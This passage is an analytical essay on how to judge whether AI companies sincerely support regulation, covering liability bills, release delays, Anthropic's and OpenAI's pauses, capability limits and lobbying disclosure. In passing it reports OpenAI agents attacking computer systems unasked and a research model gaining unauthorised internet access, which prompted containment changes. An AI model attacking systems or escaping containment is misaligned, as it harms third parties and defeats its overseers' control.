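The clearest test of the companies' positions came in Illinois in 2026. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, and OpenAI supported it. PPC Land (2026) called this a notable shift for OpenAI, which until then had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to occur either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

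The bill would protect a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. In effect, it would remove liability for negligence in the largest disasters. If a model acting alone destroyed property because of a qualifying developer's carelessness, the owners could sue over $900 million in damage but not over $1 billion.

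The conditions were easy to meet:

- The protocol needed only a high-level summary of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them.
- The developer had to follow the protocol before release, but the bill didn't make protection depend on following it afterward.
- A new model needed no new documents if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.
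- A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.
- Complying with another state's substantially similar framework was enough as well, so a developer might have qualified through the work it already did for California's SB 53.

OpenAI had signed a testing agreement with the federal government in 2024 and the EU's code of practice in 2025, so it would probably have had to do very little under SB 3444. The bill did not require anyone to publish a protocol, but a developer that published nothing would have gone without the protection. The only violation the bill defined was a false or misleading certification about a federal agreement.

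According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said it supported approaches like this "because they focus on what matters most", which it described as reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. The bill's publication conditions might have encouraged some developers to plan more carefully, but the protection also removed a reason to be careful. In the table above, a safe harbor from negligence suits saves the careful developer $10 million and the careless one $400 million, so it is worth most to the developer with the most dangerous model.

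Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Hoodline (2026) described the two companies as on opposite sides and said SB 3261 relied on enforceable safety rules, incident reporting and outside audits. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought SB 3444 was a very weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass.

SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. This clause would probably have cost OpenAI much more than Anthropic, because OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT, while Anthropic's terms have required Claude users to be adults. Anthropic's support for the clause therefore shouldn't count as a costly signal, though the company may have supported the bill for its audits and regarded the clause as a good idea or an afterthought.

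Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic could have used the bill's liability protection too. It had also signed the EU code and a federal testing agreement. If the protection would have saved Anthropic $10 million and its opposition reduced the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the company gave up an expected $1 million. A reputation for accountability could be worth far more than that, so a self-serving company might have done the same.

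SB 3444 offered OpenAI a benefit and required almost nothing in return, so OpenAI's support for the bill is no evidence of sincerity. It does suggest that OpenAI was unwilling to let courts judge how careful it had been in the worst cases. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere about regulation in general, because a company can want strict rules and still think that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a new technology.

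There is too little evidence to say where Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI stood. They could have stayed silent and still gained the protection. The legislature later passed SB 315, the audit law, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WTVO's *Illinois passes comprehensive AI safety regulation with support from OpenAI, Anthropic*.

### Amodei's position and the SAFE AI Act

By the autumn of 2026, Congress was considering more liability for AI. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

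Amodei addressed liability in his November essay on his principles for federal law, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that complying with AI law should not protect a company from suits. He wrote that companies should be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. He also rejected the view that liability is enough by itself to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agreed, calling liability a vital but insufficient tool.

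This is the opposite of the approach in SB 3444, and it would rule out a safe harbor for Anthropic as well as its competitors. It also goes further than Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047. In that letter, Anthropic asked California to rely on deterrence instead of pre-harm enforcement, but Amodei now wants both.

But Amodei was only turning down a benefit. Negligence law already applies to Anthropic, so his principle would not increase the company's liability. He also insisted on fault, which rules out strict liability, an idea that was gaining support at the time. He may be right to prefer negligence, which lets a court put some of the blame on a customer who misused a model. Still, a developer that wanted to prevent strict liability would have written much the same passage.

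The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, would test this position. The draft would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to test the customer's own software, and the agent breaks into another company's network instead. Under a negligence standard, the hacked company would have to prove that the developer had been careless, but if the clause imposes liability without fault, it would only have to prove what the agent did and what damage followed.

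Amodei's November statement doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting a clause of that kind. As of December 5, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had no response to the clause on record, but this means little because the draft had come out only three days earlier. When they do respond, their positions on the clause's wording will be the most informative. A company could praise the clause while asking for a cap, a requirement to prove fault, or an exception for developers that follow the Act's safety standards, any of which could remove most of the clause's cost to the company.

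### What companies say when someone sues them

A company's lawyers will usually raise every defense they can, so contesting a lawsuit is not a sign of bad faith. The kind of defense is more revealing. A company can argue that it took reasonable care, or that its product didn't cause the injury, and still accept that it should pay for injuries its carelessness causes. A defense that would protect every developer, however careless, is harder to reconcile with public support for accountability.

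In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Those were factual disputes, but OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and violated its terms of use, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent, and it cited a clause limiting its liability. That defense is hard to reconcile with a public commitment to protecting teenagers, because it shifts responsibility to the user whom the safeguards were supposed to protect.

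Google was a defendant in a similar case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the death of a 14-year-old who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. Google said it had not built or run the service. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, which would have blocked claims about that output even if the company had been careless. In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Companies can also argue that software isn't a product. The AI LEAD Act would address that argument by applying product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, so it would be useful to compare a company's position on the bill with what its lawyers argue.

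xAI used its terms in a different way. When a woman sued it in New York in January 2026 over sexualized images of her that its chatbot Grok had produced, xAI countersued, saying that its terms required her to sue in Texas. The record on Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta is too thin for a fair comparison of how they defend themselves when someone says a chatbot injured them. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and bars minors, so it may have faced fewer such claims whatever its attitude to liability.

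### What the terms of service take back

Companies can also limit their liability through the contracts that users accept. In 2025, OpenAI's terms capped its total liability to a consumer at $100 or the amount the consumer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms had the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. Someone who had used the free version and lost $50,000 because of either company's carelessness could recover at most $100 if a court enforced the limit.

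Such clauses are ordinary in the software industry, and courts don't always enforce them, especially when someone is physically injured. They also can't bind a bystander who never agreed to them, so they would do little to protect a developer from the third-party claims that the SAFE AI Act covers. But the clauses conflict with the principle that a company should pay when it fails to take reasonable care. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI and bar liability waivers and forced arbitration. It would also void contracts that make someone else cover a frontier developer's losses.

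AI companies accept liability by contract when customers insist on it. In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. Those promises could be expensive to keep, but they helped sell the product, so even a self-serving company had good reason to make them.

A company that believes in liability for negligence could remove the $100 limit on its own liability for physical injuries and large financial losses that its negligence causes. Unlike an endorsement, this would cost the company the same whether or not any bill passed, and a careless company would expect to pay much more than a careful one.

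## Does the company back rules that delay its own models?

A delay costs a developer money even if its model turns out to be safe, while liability costs money only if the model harms someone. Backing a delay can therefore be a bigger sacrifice than accepting liability. The size of the sacrifice depends on what the rule delays and whether competitors have to wait too.

### Four kinds of delay

People who talk about slowing AI down may have any of these in mind:

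- Under a rule requiring approval before release, no covered developer can release a new model until a regulator agrees. The MONITOR Act would do this. The wait has no fixed length.
- A waiting period before release makes every covered developer hold a finished model back for a set number of days.
- A limit on using a new model to build its successor lets developers sell the model immediately, but for a set time they can't use it for research on more capable models.
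- A conditional pause binds nobody until enough other developers agree to pause too. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together, as Quartz (2026) reported.

A company can also delay its own models without any law, but this binds only that company, and only until it changes its mind.

The limit on building successors targets recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet, but that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

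A rule that delays only a model's release still lets the developer use the model inside the company before selling it. A rule that delays internal use has to specify when the delay begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the developer gives an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ends, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. Without such a provision, a developer could do its research with a nearly finished version and wait only before using the final one.

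### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's profit, spread evenly over the year. Each day of delay then costs about $27 million if the company waits alone.

If every rival has to wait as well, much of that loss disappears. Suppose $8 billion of the $10 billion is business the company would lose to rivals with newer models if it alone had to wait. If the rivals' new models are delayed too, the company keeps that business and loses only the other $2 billion a year.

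A company that already sells the best model may even gain from a delay that applies to everyone. Suppose rivals' next models will take $6 billion a year from it whether or not it releases a new one, and its own new model would add $2 billion a year. The delay postpones both, so the company is better off by $4 billion a year while it lasts.

| Length of delay | The company waits alone | Every developer waits | Every developer waits, and the company is the leader |
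|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Loses $0.4 billion | Loses $0.1 billion | Gains $0.2 billion |
| 60 days | Loses $1.6 billion | Loses $0.3 billion | Gains $0.7 billion |
| 90 days | Loses $2.5 billion | Loses $0.5 billion | Gains $1.0 billion |

Real sales aren't spread evenly over time. If developers recoup much of a model's cost in the first few months, as Dean Ball argued, a developer that waits alone loses more than the table shows. A rule that binds only American developers falls between the first two columns, because foreign competitors can keep releasing models.

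A delay can also help a company that is behind. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated xAI. The pause would have held OpenAI back while xAI caught up. Musk had warned about AI for years and may have meant what he signed, but xAI had no model that the pause would have delayed.

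### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states.

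He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger. That is a reasonable explanation for his change of view. A skeptic could reply that Anthropic was a newcomer in 2023 and one of the leaders in 2026, when a delay for everyone would suit it better.

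Amodei's essay supports part of the skeptic's reply. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a self-serving developer could support a slowdown too. He also noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements tend to benefit the companies and harm their customers.

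In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed making the idea law. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wanted developers to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend this period. He also wanted the law to block developers from training or using models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

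How much the rule would burden Anthropic depends on what a new model has to be "significantly" more capable than. If it is the best model in the industry, only the leaders have to wait, and their competitors can catch up. If it is each company's own previous model, everyone near the frontier waits and the leaders keep their lead. A legislator should therefore ask Anthropic which wording it wants, because the industry-wide comparison would burden it far more whenever it is ahead.

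Another test of the proposal is whether it would provide the time that Amodei said was needed. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

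Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is small because developers would continue their research with the best AI model that had already finished its wait, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

So the first version of the rule would probably gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for, although the agency could lengthen the wait and his other proposals would add more time. Lifland still called it a good first step. The same reasoning suggests the rule would burden developers less than the 90-day figure implies.

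### The 14-day wait

Without waiting for Congress to act, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei describes its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

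The first column of the table overstates the cost of this, because Anthropic can sell the new model during the 14 days and loses only some research speed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose a new model makes research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 1.8 times as fast. Using the previous model for 14 days then loses a tenth of the work, or 1.4 days, which is about $38 million at $27 million a day.

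On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would cost about $160 million and a 90-day wait about $250 million. If being believed is worth $100 million to a self-serving company, it would adopt the 14-day wait but neither of the longer ones. The real figures could be very different, but Anthropic knows its own figures and could publish them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that we are six model generations away from AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, in which case waiting 14 days each time would delay it by 84 days in total. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do, and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless they do too.

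Häggström's principle is hard to reject if a longer wait by Anthropic alone would postpone the danger. But if OpenAI or Google would reach the same capabilities first, Anthropic could lose its lead without delaying the danger much. A sincere company that expected this might choose a 14-day wait for itself and a 60- to 90-day wait for everyone, but a self-serving company would make the same choice, so the gap between the two figures doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

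The shorter wait has some practical value. Lifland predicts that keeping to it as AI takes over more of the research would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and thinks it is good practice for longer waits. Anthropic could make it better evidence by letting METR decide which models count and say publicly if the company breaks the rule.

### Anthropic's postponed model and restricted releases

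Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

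If the next model reaches customers six weeks late and no competitor waits, the delay costs about $1.2 billion on the figures above. But Anthropic didn't stop its research, and it can build what it learns in the meantime into the model. Lifland's modeling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the product were also only three days late, the cost would be about $80 million.

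A company might postpone a model for reasons that have little to do with public safety, such as unfinished safeguards, a shortage of computing power, or an incident it would rather not discuss.

Amodei attributes the delay to unfinished safeguards, and says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work protects the public from anyone who might steal the model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a self-serving company might also have thought some delay worthwhile.

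The delay would have been a much smaller sacrifice if Anthropic was short of computing power, because a company waiting for chips can't train the model anyway. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was short of chips for this model. A journalist could ask what the company did with the computing power it had planned to use in November. Leaving the chips idle would have been a large loss, which the company could have partly offset by using them to serve customers or run other experiments.

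Amodei denied that there had been an incident, or even a credible concern about one. His denial carries more weight than most corporate statements because Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days, and misleading investors about something that important could bring lawsuits and penalties. METR's embedded evaluators may also be able to contradict him.

Anthropic also moved staff. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic gives up a lot if those people would otherwise have been improving the next model, but less if they had too few chips to work with, which is another reason to ask about the chips.

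The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. This delayed some launches. Anthropic had already restricted its most capable class of models, Mythos. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic said it wanted better safeguards before releasing models of that class generally.

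The stated reason is plausible, since a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But a very large model is expensive to run, and a company with too few chips might prefer to sell it to a few customers who pay well. Anthropic could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by announcing beforehand how well its classifiers must perform before the pause ends. If it then widened access when new chips arrived, rather than when the classifiers met that standard, the chip shortage would be the better explanation.

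The government may also have left Anthropic little choice. Hashim and colleagues write that requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If the government would have blocked a release anyway, Anthropic sacrifices nothing by holding it back. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious.

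### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, in early trading on November 30, the day of the second essay, according to the Reuters story. That rise alone doesn't show that investors thought the delays would cost the company nothing, or even help it.

Even a $1.2 billion loss is only about 0.1 percent of the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion, which is too small to detect in an 8 percent move in the share price. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, so large swings were normal.

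At most, the rise suggests that the essay didn't alarm investors. This is slight evidence that Anthropic hadn't made a ruinous sacrifice, but few people would have expected a 14-day wait and a six-week postponement to be ruinous.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work before Anthropic did. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

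OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the second pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. If the pause delayed later products by its full 11 days, it cost about $300 million on the figures above. But a company that has found a flaw in its containment has good reason to pause and fix it, even if it doesn't care about the public interest. Another escape could have led to lawsuits, new restrictions or the loss of customers.

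An incident may explain the August pause too, since METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came out eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff at the time. Both pauses are therefore weaker evidence of public-spirited motives than a delay without an incident would be. But outsiders know that OpenAI had a real problem to fix, while they mostly have to take Amodei's word for why Anthropic waited.

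The changes OpenAI made afterward may slow it more than the pauses did. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes are instalment costs, since they will slow every future model for as long as OpenAI keeps them.

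### Agreed limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

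OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity for models until their developer has shown that the safeguards are good enough.

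Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. This training can teach a model to complete a long programming task without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could obey the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

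Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, and the choice of measure can raise rivals' costs just as a compliance duty can. A perplexity limit would constrain a company that relied heavily on reinforcement learning less than one that gained more from pretraining. But his argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it would be strange for a company that only wanted a loose limit to complain that this one would be too easy to evade. Publishing the figures also lets others check them. A natural next step would be for OpenAI to say what limit it would accept and when it expects its own models to reach it.

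Lifland objects to proposals of this kind, including Amodei's, for a different reason. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so he would rather cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. A cap would leave less room for argument. A company would also find it harder to support a cap without giving something up, because it would limit research directly instead of letting the company proceed once it had persuaded a reviewer.

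OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's June call for a way to pause together both depend on other developers. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until they agree. It could make the promise firmer by signing a contract that takes effect once its main competitors sign the same one. Such a contract would be useful to the public, but the leading company would still have a selfish reason to sign, since an equal delay protects its lead. Signing would be better evidence of sincerity from a company about to overtake the leader.

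### Who supports the MONITOR Act's approval requirement

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. As of December 5, none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI had publicly endorsed its approval requirement, but two days is too short for their silence to indicate whether they support it.

Anthropic has come closest to the idea. Its June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for officials to have the power to stop or discourage companies from deploying a model that could well cause a catastrophe. It also warns against overly broad regulatory power. In November, Amodei proposed extending the blocking power to internal training and use, which a rule about release alone would not cover. He asked for a well-defined administrative process, which sounds less restrictive than the court petition in the draft bill Anthropic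 circulated in September.

But a power to block models can cost a developer much less than a requirement for approval. Suppose a regulator needs 60 days to study a model that turns out to be safe. Under a blocking power, the developer can sell the model during those 60 days and loses nothing. If it needs approval first, it has to wait, which costs $1.6 billion on the earlier figures if its competitors' models are already on sale. A company that supports a blocking power has therefore not agreed to bear the cost of an approval requirement.

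The difference also matters for safety. If the regulator is short of staff, a blocking power lets dangerous models through, while an approval requirement delays safe ones. MONITOR relies on independent organizations for testing, so the wait would depend partly on the number of qualified evaluators. A company could reasonably support approval on the condition that the regulator meets a deadline. Demanding automatic approval when the deadline passes would be less reasonable, because an overworked regulator would then approve models it had not examined.

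OpenAI has endorsed the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. FRONTIER licenses the evaluators, while MONITOR would in effect license the models, so the endorsement does not show whether OpenAI would accept MONITOR. Some reports and posts may loosely describe the endorsement as support for federal licensing of AI.

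The SAFE AI Act may be a better test of what companies think about slowing down. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models may improve and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI development. A company that endorsed the Act but did nothing to shorten that delay would accept limits on models it hasn't yet planned while remaining free to develop its next few without them.

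### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, disagreed. The supporters endorsed a slowdown that would also bind their competitors, and none of them had to delay a model to do so.

Google's conduct since then doesn't clearly show whether its support for a slowdown is sincere. On November 29, a day before Amodei asked for a limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin reported. A company can use a method and still want a law that restricts everyone's use of it, as Anthropic does. But Google has not announced a wait like Anthropic's 14 days, so its support has required little sacrifice so far.

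Microsoft and xAI have no comparable delay on record either. The record is too thin to establish even a public position for Meta on the September proposal. Any of these companies may have held back a model without announcing it, since developers often postpone products for ordinary reasons. A legislator could ask each company whether it would accept a 60-day wait before using a new model to build the next one if the law bound all its American competitors, and how long it would wait if the law did not bind them.

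## Do its political spending and private lobbying match its public position?

A company can publicly endorse audits, liability or a waiting period while its lobbyists ask legislators for something weaker. It can also say nothing and pay a trade association or campaign group to oppose the rule. An observer therefore needs to know what the company asks for in private and where its political money goes.

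### Why openness is a demanding test

Suppose a company promises to publish everything it gives legislators about AI, at a cost of $12 million a year in staff time and lost bargaining room. That is the only cost if the company asks for the same things in private as in public. But if it has been privately asking for exceptions worth $300 million, it will probably lose those too, because legislators would be embarrassed to grant them publicly. If being believed is worth $100 million, only a company whose private requests match its public position will publish.

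This test only checks whether a company is consistent, so a developer that openly wants a rule because it would burden competitors can pass. The test also fails if the company can make its awkward requests through channels the promise doesn't cover, such as phone calls or a trade association. The company then keeps the $300 million, and the promise again costs it only $12 million.

If a company refuses to publish its proposals, that is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes want confidential help with drafting, and a developer may need to describe a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But the company could still publish its proposals a month later, with the sensitive passages removed.

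### What the law makes companies disclose

Companies that lobby the US government have to file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, which collects these reports, describes them as showing who lobbied, for whom, on what, and at what cost. The reports usually name the bills, but a company doesn't have to disclose whether it wanted a bill to pass, which legislators it met, or what text it gave them. Two developers could each spend $200,000 lobbying on the FRONTIER Act, one to strengthen it and the other to defeat it, and file reports that look the same.

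The Act also misses people who lobby only occasionally. Broadly, employees have to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company over three months, so a chief executive who calls a few senators normally doesn't have to.

States differ in what they require lobbyists to disclose. California's reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not its position, although companies often state their position in letters that the legislature's bill analyses mention. Massachusetts, Colorado and Iowa make lobbyists declare whether they support or oppose a bill. Even a declared position can mislead. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could both have registered support for the Massachusetts AI bill while wanting different versions of it.

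The European Union's Transparency Register shows roughly how much an organization spends on lobbying each year and which laws it tries to influence. Commissioners, senior officials and members of the European Parliament publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists. The public can also request documents that companies have sent to the European Commission. The American public records law, the Freedom of Information Act, doesn't apply to Congress, so a draft bill that a company gives to a congressional office may become public only if someone leaks it.

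Companies can also lobby through trade associations, which file their own reports. Those reports don't show which member asked for what. According to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026), 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

Money spent on elections can be even harder to trace. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. They must name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their funders.

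### Influence that lobbying reports miss

Much of a company's influence doesn't involve lobbying in the legal sense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American AI policy. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

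| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Lobbying reports cover only part of the advocacy in this list. They don't show, for example, that a company paid for the research a legislator relied on. But the counts only show how often experts thought of each channel, so they don't measure how much each one changed policy.

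Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies, and checked 100 articles for them. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025, sampled from 181 the team had judged relevant by title.

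Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. In the end they counted 249 instances, 79 in the forum's articles and 170 in Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. In 49 articles the team also found a story that justified the capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

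The initial disagreement suggests that capture is hard to recognize even with a list of mechanisms. The list is also very broad, counting any lobbying as a mechanism of capture, so a developer that lobbied for a stricter law would add to the total just like one that lobbied against it. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs.

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum's articles but only 3 percent of Reuters's. The forum deliberately focused its collection on regulatory capture, which explains some of the gap. Still, a voter who follows general news will probably read a lot about companies' public positions on AI regulation and very little about what their lobbyists ask for.

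### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

ExxonMobil publicly backed a carbon tax in 2009, when Congress was considering a cap-and-trade bill instead. It was still backing one in June 2021, when Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy thought he was talking to recruiters, but they worked for Greenpeace UK's investigative unit. He said that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one "gives us a talking point". He also explained how the company let trade associations take criticism on its behalf.

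Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that the remarks did not represent the company's position and that it remained committed to carbon pricing. That August, the Climate Leadership Council, a group that promotes a carbon tax, suspended ExxonMobil, one of its founding members.

McCoy thought he was being considered for a job and may have exaggerated his cunning, so the recording doesn't prove that his superiors agreed with him. But his explanation fits the discount for influence well, and for 12 years ExxonMobil had been able to claim credit for endorsing the tax. Even without the recording, an observer could have asked how hard ExxonMobil worked to get the tax passed, and what it did about climate bills that had a better chance.

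### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month, TIME published documents about OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Brussels, obtained through records requests to the European Commission.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act. Lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties on testing, transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also objected to an amendment that could have put ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E in the high-risk category. The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 left that wording out and gave the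 makers of such models lighter duties.

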